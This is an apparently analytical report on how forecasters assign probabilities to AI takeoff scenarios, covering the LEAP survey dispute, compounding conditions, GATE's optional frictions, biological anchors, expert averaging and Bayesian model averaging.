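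The office also groups its scenarios by AI capability in 2030: AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most of them, or outperforms experts at virtually all. These groups come much closer to being mutually exclusive. But even the lowest capability score means AI "substantially more capable" than today's, so no group covers stagnation, and all three describe outcomes rather than causes. A friction tree can make better use of the scenarios by branching on the causes in their stories. Two yes-or-no conditions, whether a conflict disrupts chip supplies before 2030 and whether AI investment crashes, give four endpoints that cover every case.

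### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the survey, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks.

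The institute then asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as "best matching" the general level of progress. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. The institute first published these figures as the probability of each scenario.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bouchard (2025) objected that even the slowest option required a great deal of progress and that respondents could not choose stagnation. Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the LEAP report, replied that "best matching" also covers futures slower than the slow scenario. Murphy added that the question was not meant to capture extremes, that more scenarios would burden respondents, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

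Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that the experts did not seem to find the slow scenario demanding, since they gave it only 28%. Bouchard answered that a result of 95% would have allowed the opposite defence, that respondents had seen past the wording. If any result can be used to defend the question against a charge of bias, then no result can show that it is unbiased, and the only real test is to ask a second version of the question. That seems right to me as a matter of survey design, whatever one thinks of the scenario.

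The slow scenario looked ambitious in 2025, but its software requirements have turned out to be less demanding than Bouchard thought. The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that, by February 2026, leading models could complete software tasks that take people about 12 hours roughly half the time. That put the scenario partly within reach, although benchmark tasks are tidier than freelance jobs and the estimate doesn't cover household robots.

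Murphy's defence meets the formal requirements, because assigning every future to the scenario it most resembles makes the three scenarios mutually exclusive and exhaustive. But the slow branch then includes total stagnation, so a forecaster who applied the outcome described in the slow scenario to the whole 28% would overstate progress. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) avoids this by using separate scenarios for stalled and slowing progress.

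Bouchard's second complaint was that the institute had dropped the words "best matching" when it reported the results. Murphy agreed and promised to restore them.

The question asks for a share of votes, which is the most serious problem for anyone who wants branch probabilities. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal gives the example of an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. On a panel of 57, this expert expects 49 members to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and about 11 to choose it by mistake if it isn't (titotal's text has 13, but the stated totals fit 11). The expected number of "rapid" votes is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11, or about 20, so the expert's best answer under the survey's scoring rule is 35% rather than 23%.

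The same arithmetic also converts an answer back into a belief. On titotal's invented panel, an expert whose best answer was 23% would think rapid progress only about 6% likely. Nobody knows how many respondents reasoned this way. David Mathers, a forecaster on the panel, admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects that many others simply gave their own probability of rapid progress.

The institute corrected its wording so that the 23% now refers to the share of panelists. It defended the question, arguing that votes can be counted in 2030, so the forecasts can be scored, and that a panel's collective judgement is more trustworthy than one expert's. It also said the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings. titotal accepted much of this but pointed out that one number cannot separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel, and proposed asking for the direct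 probability alongside questions that can be scored.

A later LEAP question is easier to use because its answer is the probability of a definite event, as a branch requires. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists gave the probability that more than half of them would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%, though the outcome still depends on how the panel votes.

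### Frictions that bind together

The probability that no friction binds depends on both how likely each friction is to bind and whether they tend to bind together. Suppose there are three frictions, each with a 0.5 probability of binding. The probability that none binds is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 if they are independent, but 0.5 if they always bind together.

Real frictions probably fall somewhere in between, because they share causes. A collapse in AI investment would reduce spending on chips, data and power stations at the same time. Suppose such a collapse has a 50% chance, and each friction binds with probability 0.8 if it happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. Each friction still has an overall probability of 0.5, but the chance that none binds is now 26%:

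| Frictions that bind | Independent | Shared cause | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 26% | 50% |
| One | 37.5% | 24% | 0% |
| Two | 37.5% | 24% | 0% |
| All three | 12.5% | 26% | 50% |
| Average takeoff, if it lasts one year without frictions and each friction doubles it | 3.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.5 years |

Dependence affects the extremes far more than the average. In the earlier two-friction tree, treating revenue and computing power as independent would cut the weight of the frictionless end from 0.45 to 0.34, but the total would still round to 44%. A forecaster can therefore sometimes assume independence when estimating only an average, but not when estimating the chance of a very fast takeoff.

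Frictions can also be negatively correlated. A company with plenty of chips may run out of useful data sooner, so removing one friction makes the other more likely to bind. If at least one of the three always binds, the chance of a frictionless world is zero, even though each friction alone still has a 50% chance of binding.

When several frictions share a cause, forecasters can add that cause to the tree as an earlier branch. This doubles the size of the tree, but it makes the remaining probabilities easier to judge because the frictions are closer to independent once the cause is known. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which describes a model built from linked hypotheses about AI, treats the rate at which further gains in intelligence become harder this way. That rate affects both whether an intelligence explosion occurs and how fast the economy grows if none does.

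### Long chains of conditions

A tree with many frictions has another weakness, which is easiest to see in a single long chain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, listed ten conditions for AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. The conditions include inventing the algorithms (60%), running them for under $25 an hour (16%) and building cheap, capable robots (60%). Six of the ten are the absence of a friction:

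| Condition | Probability, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

None of the six probabilities looks extreme, but their product is 17%. The product of all ten is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten conditions would each need a probability of about 93% to give even a 50% combined chance.

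The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, blames three mistakes for low answers of this kind. People estimate each condition's probability as seen from today instead of assuming that all the earlier conditions have come true. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also avoid assigning very high probabilities, so every extra stage lowers the total.

Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 named six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, for a total of about 2%. After Trump had cleared four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets implied 74%. Someone who had really imagined Trump clearing the first four hurdles would have concluded that he was a much stronger candidate than expected. But one surprising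 election can't show that the method is generally biased, and a commenter from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, said that its best forecasters broke questions down like this all the time.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders deny making these mistakes. They say their conditions are general enough to cover different technical routes and that they adjusted for earlier successes. In a world on course for such AI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, which raises some probabilities. They also expect governments to regulate more and wars to become more likely, which lowers others. So conditioning properly does not always raise the estimate. Doing it ten times in a row is still hard, and readers can't tell from the published numbers whether they adjusted enough.

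Alternative routes can matter as much as conditioning. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, an intelligence explosion can come through software or hardware, and each route has its own conditions. If each required three conditions with probabilities of 0.6, each route would have a 22% chance. The chance of at least one would be 39% if the routes were independent. Adding the two probabilities gives 43%, which counts futures with both routes twice. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* also describes how the total can be far too high if a forecaster slightly overestimates each of many routes and adds them up.

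A tree handles alternatives better than a chain because it keeps the paths on which a condition fails. A war that delays AI by five years counts as a failure in the 2043 chain, but in a tree it leads to an outcome with a later date. But the frictionless outcome still depends on a chain, since every friction must be absent. Ten independent frictions with a probability of only 0.2 each leave it with an 11% chance. A forecaster who keeps listing frictions can therefore make takeoff look slow without learning anything new about AI. As a check, the forecaster can estimate the chance of a frictionless world directly before multiplying. If the two answers are far apart, either the direct estimate left out some frictions or the conditional probabilities don't reflect what the frictions have in common.

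### GATE's optional frictions as branches

Forecasters can take some branches from GATE, which comes with frictions that users can switch on. Epoch AI's paper *GATE* (2025) lists two add-ons, while Potlogea and Ho count three. They include the treatment of displaced workers, which the paper describes as a choice within the main model. All three are off in the default run.

GATE has a single imaginary planner who decides how much the world invests, and two of the frictions work by changing what this planner believes. The table shows the settings that Potlogea and Ho used and the effects they reported:

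| Friction | What changes in the model | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| R&D wedge | The planner acts as if research spending were a tenth as large as it is, because developers capture only part of its value | Barely changes investment in 2025 |
| Investor uncertainty | The planner sees a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks | With the wedge, cuts 2025 investment from 24% of world output to about 15% |
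| No labour reallocation | Workers displaced by AI do not move to other tasks | No separate figure |
| All three | | World output grows 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks |

In the default run, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, so the three frictions together slow growth considerably. Even with them, growth still exceeds 30% a year around full automation.

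Three switches give a tree with eight endpoints, and these results cover only a few of them. For investment, there are figures for the default run and for the wedge with uncertainty, plus the remark that the wedge alone does little. Without a run that has uncertainty alone, a forecaster can't attribute the whole fall from 24% to 15% to uncertainty, because the wedge might still matter in combination with it. For growth, there are figures only for the default and for all three switches together. A forecaster can run the missing combinations in Epoch AI's public simulator.

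The "on" and "off" switches also fit the two requirements only roughly. The wedge can take many values, so a branch has to represent a range of them with a single run. GATE treats labour reallocation as either perfect or absent, but the real economy will almost certainly fall between the two.

The investor uncertainty switch in the *GATE* paper represents hesitation before full automation. The planner believes automation might stop at 30% of tasks, but full automation is always possible in the model, and once AI passes 30%, the planner learns this and invests accordingly. This switch is the easiest of the three to misread, because it looks like a branch in which automation could really stall. A forecaster who thinks that could happen needs a separate branch, with an outcome from outside GATE's standard runs.

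## Where scenario probabilities come from

The probabilities in the two-friction tree, such as the 0.6 chance that revenue doubles, are illustrative. A forecaster who needs real ones can give every scenario the same weight, look up how often similar things have happened, rely on one modeller's judgement, average the judgements of a panel, or use the probability distributions inside a takeoff model. All five methods involve judgement, including those that look mechanical.

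### Equal weights

A forecaster who has no reason to think one scenario more likely than another can weight them equally. Anyone can reproduce the result, and the forecaster can't nudge it by adjusting the weights.

Even with equal weights, the forecaster can shift the forecast by choosing how to divide the scenarios. With two scenarios, "frictionless" and "constrained", the frictionless one gets a weight of 1/2. If the forecaster splits "constrained" into moderate and severe, the frictionless weight falls to 1/3 without any new evidence about AI. Suppose the chance of superintelligence within three years is 60% without frictions, 30% with moderate ones and 10% with severe ones. If the forecaster treats the constrained world as one scenario and averages its chances to 20%, the overall forecast is 40%. If the forecaster treats it as two scenarios, the forecast is 33%.

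A tree offers even more ways to assign equal weights. With three yes-or-no frictions, the frictionless world gets 1/8 if all eight endpoints have equal weight, 1/4 if zero, one, two and three binding frictions have equal weight, and 1/2 if "none binds" and "at least one binds" have equal weight. Philosophers know this as a problem with the principle of indifference, the rule that equal ignorance justifies equal probability. The rule works for dice because everybody agrees on the six cases, but there is no agreed list of the ways AI progress might slow.

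Published scenario sets are a particularly bad basis for equal weights. The Centre for Future Generations chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI*, which range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, partly to be diverse and thought-provoking. Those criteria don't measure likelihood, so they give no reason to assign each scenario 20%.

Some more elaborate forecasts also use equal weights. Brendan Halstead, one of the developers of the AI Futures Model, thought its takeoffs of five years or more were mostly too slow, because the model omits automated chip research and any unprecedented growth in chip production. As the AI Futures Project describes, Halstead capped the length of each simulated takeoff at two years, five years, ten years or infinity, with equal probability, so each simulation had a 50% chance of a cap of five years or less. If the uncapped model gave a 50% chance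 of takeoff within five years, these caps would raise it to 75%. Dropping the ten-year option and weighting the other three equally would raise it to 83%, even though a ten-year cap can't bring a longer takeoff under five years.

### Historical base rates

The probabilities of some frictions can be estimated from historical records. About a dozen recessions began in the United States in the 75 years after the Second World War, or about 0.16 a year. At that rate, the chance that at least one begins during a three-year takeoff is roughly 40%. Other people can check a base rate like this, and it doesn't depend on the forecaster's opinion of AI. Wars and pandemics, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included in their chain of conditions, also have long records.

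Frictions specific to AI, such as slow adoption, are harder to estimate because the forecaster has to decide which past events count as similar. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after adoption began. But they also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and warn against assuming that historical delays will hold for AI.

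The choice of historical cases can strongly affect the probability. Suppose a forecaster picks steam power, electricity and computers, all of which took a long time to raise productivity. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, estimates the probability of another slow case as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of slow cases out of n. Three out of three gives 80%. A forecaster who picks popular internet services instead would get a much lower figure from the same rule. With no cases, the rule gives 1/2, so it starts from equal weights on slow and fast outcomes.

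A base rate may also measure the wrong delay. The electrification figure covers the time from a technology's first use to its effect on the economy. A forecaster could use it to weight the revenue branch of a friction tree, because that delay affects how soon AI earns enough to pay for more chips. It is little help in estimating how fast software can improve inside one AI company, which can use a new model in its own research long before the wider economy adapts.

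### One modeller's judgement

A modeller knows what the equations leave out and can correct for it. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland published both the model's output with his own parameters and the forecast he actually believed:

| Quantity | Model output | Lifland's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of the Automated Coder | Late 2030 | Mid 2032 |
| 90th percentile for the same milestone | 2062 | 2085 |
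| Automated Coder to superintelligence in under one year | 26% | 30% |
| Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland expected coding automation to arrive later than in the model, but takeoff to go faster after that. Lifland chose a later date mainly to account for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model, and because the model implicitly assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland guessed that modelling data properly would lengthen timelines a bit, at least where AI-generated training data is a poor substitute for real data.

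The faster takeoff forecast accounts for accelerators that the model leaves out, including AI that automates chip design, chip production and the wider economy. This automation takes longer to have an effect than better software, but Lifland thought it might make a substantial difference within a year. Companies with vast amounts of AI labour could also shift to research that needs fewer experiments, so limited compute would slow them down less. Lifland expected that accounting for unknown mistakes in the model would make the forecast slower on balance, but judged the accelerators more important.

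Lifland gave no weight for these outside considerations, but the published percentages imply a minimum. Treat the forecast as a mixture in which the model has weight 1 − w and everything else has weight w. If q is the chance of a takeoff within three years under everything else, then

0.60 = (1 − w) × 0.43 + w × q

Since q cannot exceed 1, the smallest possible w is (0.60 − 0.43)/(1 − 0.43), or about 0.30. Lifland's forecast therefore puts at least 30% of its weight on considerations outside the model. The weight is that low only if those considerations make a three-year takeoff certain. If they make it 80% likely, the weight is 46%.

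The same fraction can be interpreted even if Lifland never thought in terms of a mixture. In the model, 57% of takeoffs last longer than three years or never finish. For 60% of takeoffs to finish within three years, Lifland has to move at least 30% of that slower group to under three years.

The same calculation for takeoffs that last under one year gives a minimum of only 5%. If w is 0.30 and q is 1, the outside considerations must give a 39% chance of takeoff within one year to match Lifland's 30%. That fits his reasons, because new chip factories can do much more in three years than in one.

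Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's developers, kept the model's median date for coding automation but widened the range on both sides. He also moved some probability from slow takeoff to fast takeoff, and said he "just eyeballed" the resulting distribution. He trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on arrival dates, and thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about parameter values.

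The case for adjustments like these is that leaving them out is also a judgement, because it assumes that everything missing from the model cancels out. Lifland also had some evidence that his corrections worked. The earlier AI 2027 model put the superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in December 2028. Lifland moved his own median later, to 2030, and by the end of 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

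That evidence has since weakened. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder to mid 2030, mostly because the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling faster than he had thought. By November, the simulations that matched METR's estimate of recent progress gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone. If that is roughly right, the correction for unknown mistakes moved the forecast in the wrong direction both times. Two related forecasts are too few to judge a forecaster by, but they show that expecting a model to be wrong is not by itself a reason to expect slower progress.

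Even forecasters can lose track of what their judgements cover. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its supplementary material had implied its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention. But its forecasters had not thought much about these, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. They now forecast what will happen if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who had used the earlier numbers in a friction tree could not have known whether to add a branch for regulation.

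### The biological anchors

The best-known early example of one person's weights on rival hypotheses about AI is a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy by Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra wanted to know how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and used the human brain as a guide. Since there are several ways to do that, the report sets out six hypotheses:

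| Hypothesis | What sets the amount of computation | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with about the brain's power that gets useful feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% or 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback taking up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
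| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback taking up to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% or 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | The activity of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | All six are much too low | | 10% |

The medians come from a summary by Epoch AI, which gives the short horizon a weight of 15% and the long horizon 20%. A table in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* reverses these two weights. The other weights are the same in both sources, and the three neural network hypotheses total 65% in each.

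The weights are subjective, but Cotra lowered them for hypotheses that made AI developers' lack of success so far surprising. The lifetime hypothesis got little weight because it implied that companies could probably have trained transformative AI already, or could do so for between $30 million and $1 billion. Several could afford that, and none had succeeded. The genome hypothesis also lost weight because it implied that a system about as powerful as a mouse's brain could learn to pick up new video games for a few million dollars in training costs, and nobody had built one. Reserving 10% for "none of these" is also good practice, because otherwise the listed hypotheses would receive all of the probability.

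Cotra's median date was about 2050, which now looks decades too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that the weights on the hypotheses contributed little to the error. The extreme hypotheses roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible hypothesis hardly changes the estimate. The error came from underestimating how fast effective compute would grow. Cotra and later Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth a year, while Epoch AI's data showed 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from algorithms, whose efficiency rose by about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%.

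The largest AI systems of 2020 were about twelve orders of magnitude below the middle of Cotra's range. In a simplified calculation, closing that gap takes 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold, a difference of ten years. Moving from the short-horizon hypothesis to the long-horizon one adds five orders of magnitude, or nine years at the slower rate. The wrong growth rate therefore shifted the forecast about as much as switching between two of the main hypotheses would have.

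Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Most of the debate at the time was about the anchors, perhaps because they were strange and had visible weights. But all six hypotheses used similar forecasts of algorithmic progress, so changing the weights could not have corrected an error common to all of them.

### Averaged expert judgement

Averaging many people's probabilities reduces the influence of any one person's mistakes, as long as the mistakes point in different directions. The method has done reasonably well on short-term questions about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the median forecasts in a survey with the results. For FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast for the best AI score was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecasts were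 less accurate for OSWorld, which tests computer use (forecast 60%, result 72.6%), and for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench (forecast 62%, result 82%).

Those questions resolved within a year and had clear answers. Takeoff scenarios have neither advantage, and as Sarma and colleagues note, experts have no track record of predicting AGI. Forecasts also depend heavily on how a question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which sounds like almost the same thing. Averaging forecasts can't remove an error that the wording causes in all of them.

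Asking experts does not remove the problem with equal weights either. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities are biased towards an even split over whichever categories they are shown. An expert shown "frictionless" and "constrained" is therefore likely to give "frictionless" a higher probability than an expert shown "frictionless", "moderate" and "severe". A survey can test for this by giving each half of the panel a different list.

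Scenario probabilities also depend on who is on the panel. Suppose 40 economists give rapid takeoff a 20% chance, and ten AI researchers give it 60%. Averaging across all 50 people gives 28%, while weighting the two professions equally gives 40%. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters and specialists in one tournament still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion. When groups disagree that persistently, the average depends largely on how many people from each group the organisers invited.

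### Parameter distributions cut into bands

A forecaster can get scenario weights from a takeoff model with uncertain inputs by dividing the range of one quantity into bands and finding the share of simulations in each. In the AI Futures Model, a natural choice is how long each doubling of research speed takes compared with the one before, if only research taste improves. With Lifland's original parameters, doubling times shorten at least as fast as in the AI 2027 model in 17% of simulations, more gradually in 21%, and not at all in 62%.

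Bands like these can't overlap or leave gaps, and every band comes with simulations that show what happens in it. The weights also reflect how the inputs depend on each other. The AI Futures Project found that among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the share in the fastest band rises from 17% to 35%. This is partly because the developers assumed that fast progress in coding tends to go with fast progress in research taste. If that assumption is right, a forecaster who thinks AI will automate coding soon should use the conditional figure. Kokotajlo was not sure it is right, because if coding automation comes late, so much computing power may have accumulated by then that takeoff would be extremely fast.

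The weights are no more reliable than the distribution they are calculated from, which someone had to choose. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents two sets of simulations of Davidson's 2023 model, one using the standard distribution for the computation that powerful AI will need and the other using a more aggressive one. The same bands would have different weights under the two distributions.

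Even an apparently neutral distribution involves a choice. Take Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, the returns to research effort, where 1 is the threshold for acceleration. A modeller who knows only the range might spread the probability evenly across it. But the length of each doubling in their model depends on 1/r, so spreading the probability evenly over 1/r seems just as reasonable:

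| Quantity with an even spread of probability | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|
| r | 81.3% |
| Logarithm of r | 58.3% |
| 1/r | 32.5% |

This is the same problem as with equal weights, but over a continuous range instead of a list. Using the logarithm reproduces Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2, but that doesn't make it a neutral choice.

Bands can't represent anything the model omits, so they are most useful for factors that slow takeoff and are already in its equations, such as how much scarce compute limits research.

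### Whether the weights are probabilities

Each of these methods produces numbers that sum to one. In seismology, the dispute over whether such numbers are probabilities affects how engineers design dams and nuclear power stations.

Each path through a seismic logic tree gives an annual probability that shaking at a site will exceed some level. Suppose that paths with a total weight of 90% give a probability of 1 in 100,000, and one path with a weight of 10% gives 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the weighted mean is about 1 in 9,200, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the one pessimistic path. The mean is the probability of the shaking only if the weights are the probabilities that each path is right, rather than ratings of model quality.

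Abrahamson and Bommer (2005), in *Probability and Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard Analysis*, argued that branch weights express experts' confidence in the merits of different models and are not strictly probabilities. They objected to relying on the mean, which a few extreme branches can dominate when the hazard is rare. They preferred fractiles, such as the value that 85% of the weight falls below, because the user then has to decide openly how much protection to have against the models being wrong. McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005) replied in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* that a safety decision needs one probability for the event, and that the mean is the figure that accounts for all the uncertainty.

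The same choice between mean and median arises for takeoff. A frictionless world might have a weight of 10% and a 60% chance of superintelligence within a year, while the chance in every other scenario is 1%. The mean is then 6.9% and the median is 1%. A government deciding whether to prepare would want the mean, but only if the 10% weight really is a probability.

Analysts can't turn weights into probabilities just by making them add up to one. Scherbaum and Kuehn (2011), in *Logic Tree Branch Weights and Probabilities*, criticised scoring each model for quality and then dividing each score by the total. Suppose one model scores 5 and every other model scores 3. With two models, the better one gets a weight of 63%. With twenty, it gets 8%, only slightly more than the 5% it would get if all were weighted equally. The results then barely respond to the scores, which analysts may mistake for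 robustness. Scherbaum and Kuehn concluded that experts should accept from the start that they are assigning probabilities and choose the numbers accordingly.

Musson proposes treating a model's weight as the probability that the model is the best one available, and rejects treating it as the probability that the model is true. His proposal satisfies the rules of probability because, barring ties, exactly one model on any list is the best.

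Assigning each model a probability of being the best available isn't enough to justify taking a weighted mean of their forecasts. Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure that the AI Futures Model is the best takeoff model available, and the model gives a 43% chance of superintelligence within three years. Multiplying the two numbers makes sense only if the forecaster would also believe 43% on learning that the model was the best. Even Lifland, who helped build the model, raised the figure to 60%. The best model of a poorly understood process can still be badly wrong.

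Weights on events have a clearer meaning than weights on models. A subjective probability is commonly defined as a fair price for a bet, so someone who gives an event a probability of 0.3 should be willing to pay 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it happens. People can settle a bet on whether a company's computing power doubles within a year, but they would struggle to settle one on which takeoff equation is best.

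Climate scientists have had a similar argument about events rather than models. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions and deliberately gave them no probabilities. The next year, it projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, Stephen Schneider (2001) objected that policymakers could not tell whether the top of that range was likely or extremely remote. He argued that if the experts refused to give probabilities, users with less knowledge would make up their own.

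Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had worked on the scenarios, answered in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They argued that probability in the natural sciences rests on repeated observations, but the future of society happens only once. Social and economic variables also depend on one another, so analysts can't combine them freely. For example, zero economic growth is unlikely to go with rapid technological change. They feared that attaching probabilities to scenarios would replace real uncertainty with spurious expert opinion.

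The objection about repetition is too broad, since it would also rule out probabilities for elections and wars, on which forecasters have measurable track records. Dependence between events is a good reason not to multiply their separate probabilities together, but a tree can account for it with conditional probabilities. The objection about spurious precision is harder to answer, and Cotra's report is a fair example. According to Astral Codex Ten, the report gave less than a 10% chance that AGI would arrive as early as most forecasters now expect.

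Events since 2001 mostly support Schneider's prediction about users. Wigley and Raper (2001), in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, gave the IPCC's scenarios equal weight and got a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C. But the effect of equal weighting depended on how the IPCC had divided up its scenarios. The A1 family, which has rapid economic growth, contains 17 of the 40 scenarios and three of the six that the IPCC highlighted. It would get 43% of the weight if all 40 scenarios were weighted equally, 50% if the six highlighted ones were, and 25% if the four families were. Later, many researchers treated RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario, as "business as usual", although its designers had not presented it as the most likely outcome. Hausfather and Peters (2020) criticised the practice in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*.

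Some of the AI literature also argues against relying on probabilities. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to focus on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to prepare for, instead of debating precise probabilities. They point out that defence planners prepare for contingencies without waiting for agreement on the odds. This is sensible advice for deciding which plans to write, but a government that has to divide a limited budget among those plans will weight the scenarios, at least implicitly.

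Probabilities are harder to assign when a scenario depends on policy. A government that asks how likely AI regulation is to slow takeoff is partly asking about its own future decisions, and the answer may change them. The IPCC's 2000 scenarios left out new climate policies, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts now leave out deliberate slowdowns. A forecaster can do the same in a friction tree by assigning probabilities only to technical and economic frictions, such as a chip shortage, and running the tree separately for each policy the government is considering.

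## Bayesian model averaging when there is no likelihood

A forecaster who has put weights on rival takeoff models can combine them by Bayesian model averaging (BMA), which revises the weights in light of data and then averages the models' forecasts. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, write the average as

p(Δ | y) = Σₖ p(Δ | Mₖ, y) × p(Mₖ | y)

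Here Δ is the quantity of interest, such as the length of takeoff, y is the data observed so far, and Mₖ is the kth model on the list. The term p(Δ | Mₖ, y) is that model's own forecast after fitting to the data, and p(Mₖ | y) is the model's weight, which comes from Bayes' theorem:

p(Mₖ | y) = p(y | Mₖ) p(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(y | Mⱼ) p(Mⱼ)

The prior weight p(Mₖ) is the forecaster's probability for the model before seeing the data. The marginal likelihood p(y | Mₖ) is the probability that the model gives to the data, averaged over all the parameter values it allows:

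p(y | Mₖ) = ∫ p(y | θₖ, Mₖ) p(θₖ | Mₖ) dθₖ

where θₖ stands for the model's parameters and p(θₖ | Mₖ) for the distribution the modeller gives them in advance.

If there are no data, or if every model gives the data the same probability, the likelihoods cancel and each weight stays at its prior value. The formula shrinks to

p(Δ) = Σₖ p(Δ | Mₖ) × p(Mₖ)

Without a likelihood, Bayesian model averaging is just the law of total probability applied to someone's credences. Suppose a forecaster puts 0.7 on a model that gives a 60% chance of takeoff within three years and 0.3 on a model that gives 20%. The average is 48%. A colleague with the opposite weights gets 32%, and the calculation has no step that would bring the two forecasts closer together.

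### What the name assumes

For the average to mean what statisticians usually mean by BMA, three things have to be true:

1. One of the models on the list is the true process.
2. Every model assigns a probability to the same data.
3. Those data bear on the period that the forecaster wants to predict.

Statisticians call a list of models M-closed if it contains the true process. If the truth is not on the list and nobody can write it down, the problem is M-open. In the intermediate M-complete case, researchers believe a fuller model but use simpler ones for convenience. Li and Dunson (2018), in *Comparing and weighting imperfect models using D-probabilities*, call the M-closed assumption "arguably always flawed". It certainly fails for takeoff, because each model reduces thousands of researchers and millions of chips to a few equations. Ord's work on functional form shows how much can depend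 on an equation that nobody included.

A forecaster could try to repair the list by adding "none of these", as Cotra did for the biological anchors. But "none of these" isn't a model and gives no probability to any data, so the forecaster has to make up that probability, and it determines how much a miss counts against the listed models. Suppose "none of these" starts with a weight of 10%, and the listed models gave a 4% chance to a speed-up in AI progress that then happened. (The AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts for November 2026 were below 4%.) The weight of "none of these" rises to 58% if the forecaster decides it would have given the speed-up a 50% chance, but only to 22% if they choose 10%.

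The current models also don't assign probabilities to the same data. Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when AI has fully automated research, so events in 2026 can't raise or lower its likelihood. Ord's equations don't include probabilities. The AI Futures Model gives a distribution for how much AI speeds up research, and GATE gives a path for investment, but a likelihood for one quantity can't be compared with a likelihood for the other.

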